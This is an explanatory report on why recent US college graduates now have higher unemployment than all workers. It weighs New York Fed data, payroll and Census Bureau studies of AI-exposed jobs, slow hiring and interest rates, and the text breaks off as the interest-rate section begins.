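# The unemployment gap between recent US college graduates and all workers, and the debate over AI's role

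## The New York Fed series and the unemployment gap

Recent US college graduates have a higher unemployment rate than the workforce as a whole, after decades of having a lower one. Since 2025, many commentators have taken this reversal as an early sign that artificial intelligence is replacing entry-level office work. Some economists find support for that view in the payroll records of young workers, while others blame interest rates, slow hiring or remote work. Both groups usually start from the same quarterly series, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed).

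### How the bank builds the series

The New York Fed publishes the series on a web page titled *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates*. The bank launched the page in January 2016 because timely information on graduates' job prospects was hard to find, according to *Just Released* (2016), a post on its research blog, Liberty Street Economics. The data begin in 1990, and the bank typically adds another quarter each February, May, August and November.

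The numbers come from the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey also used to calculate the official US unemployment rate. In its chart notes, the New York Fed (2026) defines recent graduates as people aged 22 to 27 with a bachelor's degree or higher. Because the definition uses age rather than graduation date, it includes a 27-year-old who has worked for five years but excludes a 35-year-old who finished college last spring. "All workers" are people aged 16 to 65 at every level of education, including recent graduates. The bank excludes anyone currently enrolled in school, seasonally adjusts the rates and smooths them with a three-month moving average. It estimated the rates for October 2025 because data for that month are missing.

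The unemployment rate is the share of people working or actively looking for work who have no job. NCES's *Digest of Education Statistics* (2019), a federal compendium, defines actively looking as having made specific efforts to find a job during the previous four weeks. Someone who stops applying drops out of the calculation, and the rate goes down even though nobody has found work.

A graduate who waits tables counts as employed, so the bank separately measures underemployment, the share of employed graduates whose job does not typically require a degree. It classifies jobs using O*NET, a Labor Department database that includes a questionnaire on the education each occupation needs. If at least half the people in an occupation say a bachelor's degree is necessary, the bank treats it as a college job. By this measure, 41.5% of employed recent graduates were underemployed in the first quarter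 of 2026. Not all of them were in poorly paid or unskilled work, since many decent jobs fall below the 50% threshold.

### When the lines crossed

The gap here is the unemployment rate of recent graduates minus that of all workers, in percentage points. It was negative for most of the record. In *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker*, the AI researcher Randal Olson charted it as a 12-month average using New York Fed data and found that graduates' advantage peaked at about 2.7 points in mid-2010, when unemployment was around 7% for graduates and close to 10% for all workers. Recessions hit construction and manufacturing early, and relatively few people in those industries have degrees.

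Recent graduates lost their unemployment advantage in the last quarter of 2018 or just after. According to Mark Skinner of SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy, the bank's chart shows the two rates close together from 2015 until October 2018, when the graduates' rate rose above that of all workers and stayed there. Olson's line crosses zero in February 2019. The dates are compatible because Olson's 12-month average reacts later than the bank's three-month average.

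The gap opened before the pandemic, and well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Both unemployment rates rose sharply in 2020, but by Olson's account the gap between them held roughly steady through 2021.

Olson concludes that the timing rules out generative AI as an explanation. That holds for the crossing, when recent graduates' unemployment rate rose above the rate for all workers. But the gap grew from close to zero in early 2019 to 1.4 percentage points by early 2026, and this widening may have a different cause. Much of it is recent. Georgetown CEW, a research center on education and work, cites the bank's figures as first published, which put unemployment among recent graduates at 4.6% in March 2024 and 5.8% in March 2025. AI could have contributed to the later widening, but the series alone cannot confirm or exclude this.

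NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports June 2026 unemployment rates from the New York Fed's series of 5.7% for recent graduates and 4.1% for all workers, a gap of 1.6 percentage points. For early 2026, Olson gives 5.6% and 4.2%, a gap of 1.4 points, though the bank's own first-quarter summary puts the graduate rate at "about 5.7 percent", which would make the gap 1.5. In June 2025, the newsletter 1440 reported 4.9% and 4.1%, a gap of 0.8 points.

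In the third quarter of 2026, the graduates' unemployment rate fell to 5.2%, its lowest in more than a year, while underemployment rose slightly to 42.5%, according to FingerLakes1.com's *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026). The official national rate, a rough stand-in for the all-workers rate that quarter, was 4.2% in September, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment rate little changed at 4.2 percent in September 2026* (2026). It includes students and people over 65, so the last line of the table is an approximation.

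| Period | Recent graduates | All workers | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 4.9% | 4.1% | 0.8 |
| Early 2026 | 5.6% | 4.2% | 1.4 |
| June 2026 | 5.7% | 4.1% | 1.6 |
| Third quarter 2026 | 5.2% | 4.2% (official rate, September) | about 1.0 |

The New York Fed series is noisy, so a change of half a point from one quarter to the next deserves little weight. The graduates' rate fell from 5.8% to 4.9% between March and June 2025, but their prospects probably did not improve that much in one spring. David Waldron, in *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?*, rebuilt the series from the survey's individual records and got 4.6% for graduates and 4.2% for all workers in June 2025, a gap of 0.4 points. The New York Fed's figures for the same month, from the same survey, give a gap of 0.8 points.

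The longer-term change in the gap is more reliable, and most of it came from rising unemployment among recent graduates. Their rate rose from 3.6% in March 2019 to 5.6% in March 2026, according to a New York Fed (2026) media advisory. The two rates were almost equal in early 2019, so the rate for all workers must also have been near 3.6% then, and it has risen by only about half a point since.

### New entrants and experienced workers

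Most of the people in the "all workers" group are older than 27 and have been working for years. In the past, a degree more than made up for recent graduates' lack of experience. A positive gap means that it no longer does. By Olson's figures, recent graduates still had lower unemployment in early 2026 than people aged 22 to 27 without a degree, at 5.6% against 7.2%, so a positive gap does not mean that graduates would have done better without one.

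That margin over non-graduates of the same age has also shrunk. Waldron puts it at 3.8 points in 2006, 2.4 in 2019 and 1.9 in the first half of 2025. He notes that most of the narrowing came before 2019, with little change from 2023 to 2025, when generative AI spread fastest. He attributes the narrowing to non-graduates leaving the labor force. Between 2006 and 2025, the share of young people working or looking for work fell from 78.5% to 75.9% among non-graduates and from 86.3% to 85.5% among graduates. People who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed, so their exit lowered the non-graduates' unemployment rate. The share of graduates with a job was 10.6 points higher than that of non-graduates in 2006 and 10.7 points higher in early 2025.

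This is a good reason not to rely on the unemployment rate alone, but a weaker reason to dismiss the gap. Waldron's explanation concerns young non-graduates, a small part of "all workers", and his data stop in June 2025, a low point for graduate unemployment. In Olson's figures for early 2026, the margin over non-graduates is 1.6 points, slightly below Waldron's last figure.

Participation can also distort the graduates' rate, in the opposite direction. *Class of 2026* (2026), from the Economic Policy Institute, a labor-oriented think tank, found that unemployment among young graduates rose mostly because more of them were in the labor force. The share with a job had held steady since 2024.

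Comparing people of the same age is also flawed, because a 22-year-old with a new bachelor's degree is usually looking for a first real job, while one who left school at 18 may have worked for four years. When employers stop hiring but lay off few people, workers who already have jobs are fairly safe, but newcomers struggle to find work. *Measuring Grad Unemployment Properly*, a post in the Macromostly newsletter, breaks the rates down by single year of age. Even in 2018–19 and 2022–23, when jobs were plentiful, 22-year-olds with a degree had higher unemployment than those without one, and graduates had the lower rate only by their mid-twenties. For non-graduates, unemployment peaks in the late teens.

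The recent rise in unemployment is concentrated at the same ages, 18 to 22 for people without a degree and 23 upward for graduates. The New York Fed's age band of 22 to 27 therefore covers the ages when graduates are hit hardest but misses most of those ages for non-graduates. Part of what looks like a disadvantage specific to graduates is the usual disadvantage of new workers, measured at the age when graduates start work.

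John Burn-Murdoch, a data journalist at the *Financial Times*, avoided this problem by comparing people who had recently left college with people who had recently left education without a degree. Damon Yarnell's *What the Headlines Get Wrong about the Job Market for College Grads* reports that US unemployment has risen since 2022 by 1.3 percentage points among new entrants with degrees and by 2.4 points among those without. West Midlands News' *Graduates not the only losers* repeats these figures and gives rises of 1.4 and 2.4 points, respectively, for western Europe.

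Burn-Murdoch's comparison counters the claim that degrees in particular have lost their value. It also fits poorly with the AI explanation, because unemployment rose more among school-leavers, who rarely start in the office jobs that a language model might take over. But the comparison measures the rise in percentage points. School-leavers normally have a higher unemployment rate than graduates, so their proportional rise may be similar or even smaller. A broad hiring slump also doesn't rule out additional losses in a few occupations, which an average over all graduates would largely hide.

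In December 2026, the labor economist Brad Hershbein called the attention paid to graduates' unemployment being above the overall rate "misleading", in an interview quoted in the Upjohn Institute's *How is the job market for new college grads?*

### The table by college major

The bank's web page also has a table of unemployment by college major, which is the source of much of the alarm about computer science degrees. The bank takes the figures from the American Community Survey, a larger Census Bureau survey, rather than from the CPS. It updates the table once a year with data that are by then more than a year old.

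In the edition built on 2023 data, the unemployment rate was 7.5% for recent computer engineering graduates and 6.1% for those in computer science. Connor O'Brien of the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a Washington think tank, used the underlying survey to check how precise such figures could be. The survey is large, but it includes few people aged 22 to 27 who are out of school and have a degree in a given subject. EIG's *A viral chart on recent graduate unemployment is misleading* gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 11% for computer engineering. The low end would fit a booming job market, and the high end the worst of the Great Recession. The interval is 2% to 12% for physics and zero to 13% for public policy.

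O'Brien pooled six computing majors to get a bigger sample and did find a real rise in their graduates' unemployment rate, from just under 4% in 2022 to just under 6% in 2023. Yet 90% of those graduates had a job in 2023, a larger share than at any time in the decade before the pandemic.

The bank posted the current table in February 2026, using 2024 data. Ngo (2026) reported in *US's computer science grads face 5th-highest unemployment rate* that anthropology has the highest rate at 7.9%, followed by computer engineering at 7.8%, with computer science fifth at 7.0%. Computer engineering's 0.3-point increase is far too small to be meaningful given the width of O'Brien's interval. Techstrong IT compared the two editions and found that philosophy's rate rose from 3.2% to 5.1% in a single year, which is more likely to reflect sampling error than a sudden fall in demand for philosophy graduates.

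Recent computer science graduates have had a high unemployment rate in two successive editions, compared with 4.2% across all majors in the latest. Together, the two editions are somewhat better evidence of a weak market for these graduates than either alone, but they don't show what weakened it. According to CBS News, the bank's researchers pointed to technology employers pulling back after hiring too fast during the pandemic.

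### How the gap became a question about AI

Waldron traces most of the talk of AI and struggling graduates to two documents from the spring of 2025: a New York Fed report in April and a briefing by the forecasting firm Oxford Economics. The briefing, *Educated but unemployed, a rising reality for US college grads* (2025), came out on May 27. Its summary attributes the rise in graduate unemployment "primarily" to a structural shift in tech-sector hiring at a time of strong growth in labor supply. It attributes some of the rise to a return to normal after the post-pandemic surge, and adds that there are "signs" of AI displacing entry-level positions at higher rates.

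Press coverage changed the emphasis. Axios' *AI is keeping recent college grads out of work* (May 29, 2025) quoted the briefing's author, Matthew Martin, calling the findings "just some of the first evidence that we're seeing" of AI eliminating such jobs. On June 2, CNN (2025) reported the firm's statement that recent graduates' unemployment was "consistently higher" than the national rate for the first time since records began in 1980. By then, the New York Fed's data had shown higher unemployment among recent graduates than among all workers for more than six years, though this was new to most readers.

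On May 28, between the briefing and the first of these stories, Axios published an interview with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. *Behind the Curtain* (2025) contains no figures on graduate unemployment, but it describes how the losses might begin. Companies would first stop opening new positions, then stop refilling old ones, and only later replace existing workers. If that is right, newcomers would be affected first, which is why a series about people in their twenties seemed like a good place to look for early signs.

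Amodei's forecast concerned the whole workforce, and nothing on that scale has happened so far, though its five-year period runs until May 2030. In July 2026, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Fortune (2026), which reported his argument, also noted that Amodei's framing had shifted considerably over the year.

Oxford Economics made a smaller claim about what was already happening, based on indirect evidence. BigDATAwire (2025) quotes its reasoning that the high rate of AI adoption by companies in the information sector, together with a sharp drop in employment in the relevant roles since 2022, "suggested some displacement effect from AI". The Washington Informer adds that recent graduates' employment in computer and mathematical occupations had fallen by 8% since 2022, while older workers' employment in those fields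 rose slightly. O'Brien found that employment among graduates aged 22 to 27 in computer occupations was flat for much of 2023 and 2024 and then may have picked up, but cautioned that CPS estimates for such a small group are highly uncertain.

Even if the 8% figure is accurate, it fits both the briefing's main explanation and its secondary one. A technology company that hired too many people in 2021 would take on fewer graduates, and so would one that now uses AI for its junior programming work. Both are likely to be heavy users of AI. Distinguishing between the two explanations requires far more detailed records of each worker's occupation, age and employer, such as the payroll data that a group at Stanford University analyzed later in 2025.

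## The Stanford and Census Bureau studies of young workers in AI-exposed jobs

The Stanford study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, compares young people in jobs that AI could largely do with those in jobs that it could not. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen released it in August 2025 and revised it heavily a year later, with data through June 2026. Its young workers are aged 22 to 25 and include people without degrees. It measures how many of them hold jobs of a given kind, whereas the New York Fed series measures unemployment among recent graduates.

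### The payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million people in the United States. It tracks full-time workers under 70 at firms with payroll data for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which leaves between 3.5 and 5 million people a month. The household survey behind the New York Fed series is much smaller and includes only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 in any month, far too few to track.

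The sample is large, but it overrepresents big firms, manufacturers, wholesalers and people in AI-exposed occupations. Including only firms that lasted the whole period may also overstate total employment growth. Employment in the sample grew by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, about twice the 3.1% growth in national payrolls. Job titles are missing for roughly 30% of the sample, and the researchers fill in what they can from the same workers' records in other months.

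ADP supports the researchers' lab, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, as a corporate affiliate. It also sponsors an unrelated research project and has the right to review the paper to keep confidential information out. Its research arm collaborates on the lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the results every month. ADP has no obvious interest in a particular answer, but the raw records are not public, so outside economists can check only the occupation-level results that the lab publishes.

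The researchers sort jobs by AI exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work current AI could do. Their main scores come from Eloundou and colleagues, who in 2024 published the language model GPT-4's ratings of the tasks in each occupation, checked against human ratings. Brynjolfsson and colleagues rank occupations by these scores and divide them into five groups, or quintiles. Cleaners, plumbers and home health aides are in the least exposed quintile. Lawyers, financial analysts and many kinds of manager are in the fourth, and customer service representatives, accountants and software developers are in the fifth.

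The sorting is rough. Chief executives are the largest occupation in the fifth quintile of the ADP sample, ahead of customer service representatives, so some job titles were probably matched to the wrong standard occupations. A high score also does not mean that an employer has adopted AI. The researchers cannot match employers to records of AI adoption because ADP anonymizes its clients.

### Where the 19% comes from

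Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two quintiles of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed group (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

The number of young people in exposed jobs therefore fell by 11%, not 19%. Almost half of the 21-point difference comes from growth in other jobs. The measure also counts some people twice, since a young person who becomes an electrician instead of an accountant lowers employment in exposed jobs and raises it in other jobs. Across all occupations, employment at these ages fell by only 1.9%. The exposed quintiles held about 57% of the age group's jobs at the start, so their decline lowered the total by about 6 percentage points, while growth in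 other jobs raised it by about 4.

Measured by the study's current method, the shortfall grew by 4 points in eleven months, from 15% in July 2025 to 19%. Earlier versions of the study gave 13% and then 16%, the latter in the November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, but both figures came from a different method. It compared exposed and less exposed young workers within the same firm in the same month, so a firm that cut all its young staff equally did not add to the estimate. The current figure has no such adjustment, so the 6-point difference between 13% and 19% does not measure growth in the shortfall.

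The firm-adjusted results have become weaker. In the August 2025 release, employment in the most exposed quintile had fallen by 11.7 log points relative to the least exposed (at this size, a log point is close to 1%). When Brynjolfsson and colleagues apply the same rules to their current data, they get a decline of 5.3 log points, which is not statistically significant. They had improved how they assign occupations to workers, and this estimate was sensitive to the change. The decline in the fourth quintile is still significant, at 12.8 log points.

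Under a looser rule about which firms to include, both quintiles show significant declines, 6.8 log points for the fifth and 11.3 for the fourth. If AI exposure drives the decline, the most exposed jobs should have lost the most, but within firms they did not. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the revision, the three researchers accept that the sensitivity raises "legitimate questions" about how much of the pattern AI caused and how far it applies outside the sample.

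Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) also drew more cautious conclusions in the revision. In August 2025, they had presented their results as evidence consistent with AI beginning to have a "significant and disproportionate impact on entry-level workers". They still consider the results consistent with an effect of AI, but now call them early, descriptive indicators and do not claim to estimate a causal effect. They also report that some of the divergence predates ChatGPT.

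### Fewer hires, steady pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no economy-wide job loss. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed quintile grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. Experienced workers show no gap comparable to the one among young workers, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed quintiles grew by about 10%. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large change among them has little effect on the total.

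Atkinson and Yamco (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, in *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, also find some correlation between exposure and falling employment, but only for younger workers. They infer at most a slight effect on the overall unemployment rate. Such an effect could widen the gap, because it would raise unemployment among recent graduates and leave the rate for all workers almost unchanged. Any other hiring slowdown that mainly affects newcomers could do the same.

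Employment of young workers in exposed jobs fell because employers hired fewer of them, not because more left. Since 2022, hiring and departures have both slowed at every age. Among young workers, departures slowed at least as much in the most exposed quintile as in the least exposed, which is the opposite of what layoffs would produce. Dario Amodei had described companies cutting hiring first, but a company trying to save money for reasons unrelated to AI might do the same.

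The decline also appears outside the technology industry. The estimated decline for the most exposed young workers is 19.3 percentage points relative to the least exposed. It is 19.0 points when computer occupations are excluded and 16.6 when technology firms are excluded. This suggests that the decline is not entirely a correction for technology companies' overhiring in 2021, though such a correction could still explain much of the trouble among computer science graduates.

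The best evidence that AI plays a role comes from data on how people use it. Anthropic publishes an index of the tasks people bring to Claude and sorts the conversations by type. Asking Claude to format a document counts as automation, because the user hands over the whole task. Asking it to explain an idea or check a query the user has written counts as complementary use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put automation, complementary use and total use into one regression. For workers aged 22 to 25, an increase of one standard deviation in an occupation's automation score was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower. The other two scores had no significant association with employment growth. The link with automation weakened with age and was close to zero for workers over 40.

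Interest rates or a post-pandemic correction would not obviously produce that pattern. But the index covers only users of one company's product, Claude, which also classifies the conversations. The automation result holds with newer releases of the index. The decline in exposed jobs was also steepest in the states that use Claude most relative to their labor force, though those states may differ in many other ways.

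Base pay has changed little. Its growth after inflation differs only slightly between more and less exposed jobs, and starting pay for young hires has no clear relationship with exposure. The payroll records leave out bonuses, commissions and equity, which matter most in the best-paid exposed occupations, so the study could have missed cuts to them. Wages also tend to adjust slowly.

The researchers distinguish two kinds of knowledge to explain why young workers are affected and their older colleagues are not. Codified knowledge, such as accounting rules or the syntax of a programming language, can be taught from a textbook. Tacit knowledge, such as how to handle a difficult client, comes from practice. Language models learn from text, so they may replace codified knowledge more easily than tacit knowledge, and new workers have mostly codified knowledge.

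The researchers had a language model score 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 on codified knowledge and on tacit knowledge. Employment grew more slowly among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and faster among older workers in occupations where tacit knowledge matters more. The researchers describe these results as suggestive. The result for younger workers is no longer statistically significant once they account for the share of graduates in each occupation, because the occupations that rely on codified knowledge are largely those that employ graduates.

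### How far the finding reaches graduates

The same overlap affects the main result. The researchers know each worker's age and occupation, and use a national survey to find the share of workers in each occupation who have a degree. They can then control for that share, in effect comparing occupations with similar proportions of graduates, to see whether it accounts for the result.

These estimates compare only the most and least exposed quintiles, in firms with records back to 2018. With no controls, the estimate for workers aged 22 to 25 is −0.18, meaning that employment growth was 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed. Controlling for college share halves the estimate to −0.09, which is significant only at the lenient 10% level. With interest-rate and remote-work controls added, it is −0.08 and not significant. Its standard error implies a 95%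 confidence interval from about −0.19 to +0.03, which includes both zero and the original estimate. In the larger set of firms with records since 2021, controlling for college share alone shrinks the estimate from −0.19 to −0.06, which is also not significant.

Splitting the occupations by education supports the same conclusion. In occupations where at least 70% of workers have a degree, employment fell overall, and AI exposure made little difference. In those where at most 30% have one, employment grew in the least exposed jobs and shrank in the most exposed, and this gap extended to workers up to age 30.

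The link with AI exposure is therefore clearest in occupations where few workers have degrees, which makes it harder to explain graduate unemployment by that link. More than 40% of employed recent graduates are underemployed, meaning they work in jobs that don't typically require a degree, so a shortage of entry-level clerical work could hurt them too. But the usual explanation is that AI is taking junior jobs that do require a degree, and the payroll data support it less well than one would expect from the 19% figure.

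Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that controlling for college share may remove part of AI's effect. If language models are best at what people learn in formal education, then AI is causing the decline in jobs with many graduates, and −0.18, the estimate without the control, is better. If those jobs declined for a separate reason, such as the pandemic's damage to young people's skills, −0.09, the estimate with the control, is better. The researchers treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

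The reply is partly convincing, because no occupation in the least exposed quintile has a graduate share above 35%, which leaves no low-exposure graduate jobs to use as a comparison. But this also means the payroll data cannot separate the effect of AI from whatever else has hurt educated young workers.

### The payroll sample and the national survey

The New York Fed's gap is a national figure, so its comparison with the ADP results depends on whether ADP's clients resemble the rest of the country. The researchers checked their results against the American Community Survey, which runs only to 2024. Between 2022 and 2024, employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP sample was 13.2 percentage points lower in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed. In the national survey it was 2.2 points lower, with a confidence interval that includes zero. When the survey is limited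 to full-time employees, as the ADP sample is, the difference is 1.9 points.

The table breaks this comparison down by industry. Each figure is employment growth in the most exposed quintile minus growth in the least exposed, for full-time workers aged 22 to 25.

| Industry group | ADP (points) | National survey (points) | 95% interval for the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and finance | −23.1 | −21.3 | −35.3 to −7.2 |
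| Trade, transportation and utilities | −10.9 | −4.9 | −14.2 to +4.3 |
| Leisure and other services | −8.0 | −1.5 | −14.1 to +11.1 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 | +10.4 to +38.6 |
| Goods-producing | −3.7 | +5.7 | −2.3 to +13.6 |

In professional services, information and finance, the ADP sample and the national survey agree closely, so the decline there is not specific to ADP's clients. These industries account for 34% of young workers in the ADP sample but 22% in the national survey. In education, health and public administration, the survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in the exposed jobs than in the others.

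Part of the disagreement may come from how the survey weights respondents, which shifted when the Census Bureau changed its population estimates for 2024. Without weights, the national difference is 4.7 points, still only about a third of ADP's. The ADP difference has grown since 2024 to about 20 points, which the survey cannot yet confirm or contradict. But up to 2024, exposed jobs had done only slightly worse than others for young workers nationally, and such a small difference could explain little of a national rise in graduate unemployment.

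### Evidence from Census Bureau records

Administrative records avoid the sampling problems of both sources. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by Lee Tucker, uses the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which draw on government records that link workers to their employers. Tucker scores AI exposure by industry within each state, not by occupation, so an accountant and a cleaner at the same bank have the same score. The study covers workers aged 22 to 24, again with or without degrees.

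In the most exposed fifth of these industry-state groups, hires of young workers fell immediately after ChatGPT's release and stayed low. Over the next ten quarters, young workers' employment in these groups fell by 12% after statistical adjustment, while employment in less exposed industries held steady. The drop in hires accounts for most of that decline, as in the ADP data. The hires rate (new hires as a share of employment) had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because employment had shrunk. Earnings growth for young workers in the most exposed industries slowed slightly.

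Tucker's results are good evidence that the decline in hiring extends beyond ADP's clients, but weaker evidence about its cause. Tucker also compares young workers with older ones in the same industries, and finds signs that employment, hiring and departures had begun to shift around the start of the pandemic. Tucker discusses remote work and rising education levels as possible reasons, and estimates that interest-rate shocks could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment. Even so, some measures of hiring dropped abruptly for young workers, relative to older workers in the same industries, when ChatGPT came out.

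Neither study follows graduates as such, but a third, *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026), does. It scores college majors instead of jobs, combining the AI exposure scores of the occupations that recent graduates in each major typically entered before ChatGPT. Because the score depends on earlier graduates' jobs, AI's later effects on hiring cannot change it. The study then tracks employment and earnings after graduation using the Census Bureau's Post-Secondary Employment Outcomes data.

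The Census Bureau published the results in September 2026 as *Graduating into Disruption*. For the most exposed new graduates, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. This is consistent with the steady base pay in the ADP data, because pay within an occupation can stay steady while fewer graduates get into well-paid occupations.

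Of the three studies, this one covers the group most similar to the graduates in the New York Fed series, and its results fit the view that AI has made it harder to start a career. But it shares the others' main weakness, which is that other changes since 2022 may also have hurt the jobs that AI-exposed majors lead to. Its employment figure also differs from an unemployment rate, because some new graduates without a job are in graduate school or not looking for work.

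## Interest rates, slow hiring and the date the decline began

The payroll and Census Bureau studies do not rule out causes other than AI, the most ordinary of which is the business cycle. Since 2023, US employers have laid off few people but also hired few, and slow hiring does the most harm to people who need a first job.

### Few layoffs and few hires

In the St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026), the economists William Rodgers and Alice Kassens describe how unemployment can rise among new graduates while layoffs stay low. Employers grew cautious after the very tight job market that peaked in April 2023. They kept their staff but created fewer positions and replaced fewer retirees. With fewer jobs to move to, employed workers stayed where they were, which further reduced the openings that new graduates depend on.

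Between April 2023 and December 2025, the share of new-entrant college graduates with a job fell by 3.2 percentage points, while the share of 25- to 64-year-olds with a job barely changed. Atkinson and Yamco find a similar difficulty entering work in AI-exposed occupations, where young people's employment fell mainly because fewer of them moved straight from outside the labor force into a job. Layoffs and slower job-finding among the unemployed played little part.

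The monthly hires rate averaged about 3.9% in 2019 and reached 4.6% in November 2021, according to Labor Department figures that EPI tabulates. It fell to 4.0% in November 2022 and 3.3% in June 2024, and has stayed close to that level since. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports a rate of 3.4% for October 2026, with layoffs at 1%, near their historic low. The 12-month average hires rate is about as low as in 2013 and 2014, when the country was still recovering from the Great Recession.

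Weak demand may not be the only reason hiring is slow. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) points out that the labor force has shrunk since the end of 2025. But a shortage of workers should make it easier for graduates to find jobs, so it would not explain their unemployment.

Slow hiring cannot explain why recent graduates' unemployment first rose above that of all workers in late 2018 or early 2019, because employers were then hiring at about the fastest pace since 2007. Slow hiring better explains why the gap widened later, although the dates do not match exactly. Most of the decline in the hires rate had happened by mid-2024, while graduates' unemployment rose from 4.6% in March 2024 to 5.8% a year later. Some delay is expected, because each new class joins earlier graduates who are still looking for work.

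### Hiring by industry and occupation

EPI argues that employers across the economy are hiring less, and that a structural change such as AI is not the main problem. Between 2023 and 2026, the 12-month average of the hires rate fell by 0.8 percentage points overall. It fell less in the industries where young graduates tend to work, and most in leisure and hospitality, which employs about twice as large a share of young people without degrees as of young graduates.

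People often look first for AI's effects in the information sector, which includes software publishing and media. Employment there has fallen by 8.5% since 2023. But the sector employs only 2.3% of young graduates, whom EPI defines as people aged 22 to 27 whose highest degree is a bachelor's. If they lost jobs there at the sector's average rate, their total employment would fall by about 0.2%. The sector had grown so fast before 2023 that it is only 2% smaller than in 2019. A broader group of high-tech industries employs 10.3% of young graduates and has shrunk by 0.7% since 2023.

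These figures show that a slump confined to technology companies could not have caused most of the rise in graduate unemployment. They are less useful for judging AI's effect, because accountants and customer service staff work in every industry. If hospitals hire more nurses and fewer billing clerks, the industry's total hiring can still rise. The Labor Department's hiring survey also does not record workers' age or education.

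EPI's figures by occupation have a similar limitation. In EPI's analysis, 85% of young graduates work in occupational groups that have grown since 2023, but the largest group, "professional and related", includes both nurses and software developers.

Comparing young graduates with young people without degrees is more informative. Graduates' jobs are more exposed to AI, averaging 1.00 on a scale where the average occupation scores zero, compared with −0.61 for non-graduates' jobs. Yet unemployment rose by similar amounts in both groups over two to three years. If AI were the main cause, unemployment should have risen clearly more among graduates.

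The equal rise is also a problem for EPI's own explanation. Hiring fell more in the industries where non-graduates work, so a general slowdown should have raised their unemployment more than graduates'. Since the two rose equally, an additional cause, such as AI or remote work, may also have raised unemployment among graduates.

### The one-third attributed to AI skills

Rodgers and Kassens try to measure several causes together in the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026). They use individual records from the CPS, the survey behind the New York Fed series. They relate each person's employment status to personal characteristics and five outside factors: job openings, openings that require AI skills, manufacturing employment, the foreign-born population and women's federal employment. They then use these relationships to estimate how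 much of the change between April 2023 and December 2025 each factor would predict.

The unemployment rate among 18- to 24-year-olds, with or without degrees, rose by 3.5 percentage points. Fast Company Middle East's *Gen Z’s meager job prospects may not have AI to blame* lists the two main contributions as 2.9 points from scarce job openings and 1.1 points from demand for AI skills. The 1.1 points are 31% of the increase, the "one-third" that the St. Louis Fed attributes to AI. Scarce openings account for 83% by the same calculation. Together the two shares exceed 100%, so other influences must have pushed unemployment down.

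The one-third also does not mean that AI replaced a third of these workers. Rodgers and Kassens count a posting as an AI job if it requires a skill such as machine learning or generative AI. They say this shows what employers ask for, not whether firms use AI to automate work. In their interpretation, employers have raised the requirements for entry-level jobs, which shuts out applicants without AI skills.

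Their separate results for recent college graduates are more directly relevant to the gap. The table compares the predicted changes in these graduates' unemployment rate with those for new entrants with no more than a high school diploma.

| Factor | Recent college graduates (points) | High school diploma or less (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Job openings | +2.20 | +1.23 |
| AI-related job openings | +1.68 | +0.21 |
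| Manufacturing contraction | −1.60 | −0.64 |
| Foreign-born population | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| Women's federal employment | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Actual change | +1.98 | +0.19 |

Scarce openings are the largest factor for both graduates and 18- to 24-year-olds as a whole, which is why the St. Louis Fed calls the problem mainly cyclical. But AI skills are a close second for graduates. For all 18- to 24-year-olds, AI skills are one-third as large a factor as scarce openings, while the same calculation would give 85% for graduates.

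That figure is hard to believe, and so is the one for manufacturing. The model estimates that the loss of factory jobs lowered graduates' unemployment by 1.6 points, almost enough to cancel the estimated effect of AI. More likely, several of the five factors changed at the same time and the model could not separate their effects. The St. Louis Fed post gives no margins of error. Its results support the view that slow hiring matters a great deal, but the exact share for AI deserves little weight.

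The results also conflict with EPI's finding that unemployment rose about equally for young people with and without degrees. In this analysis, it rose ten times as much for graduates as for non-graduates. The two analyses define their groups differently, and EPI pools 12 months of data to reduce noise.

### The interest-rate argument

In March 2022 the Federal Reserve began its fastest series of interest-rate increases in forty years. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that these increases caused the pattern that the Stanford study linked to AI. Both work at Google, where Curto Millet is chief economist. Google sells AI products and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the Economic Innovation Group published the essay, and other researchers can license the data behind its argument.

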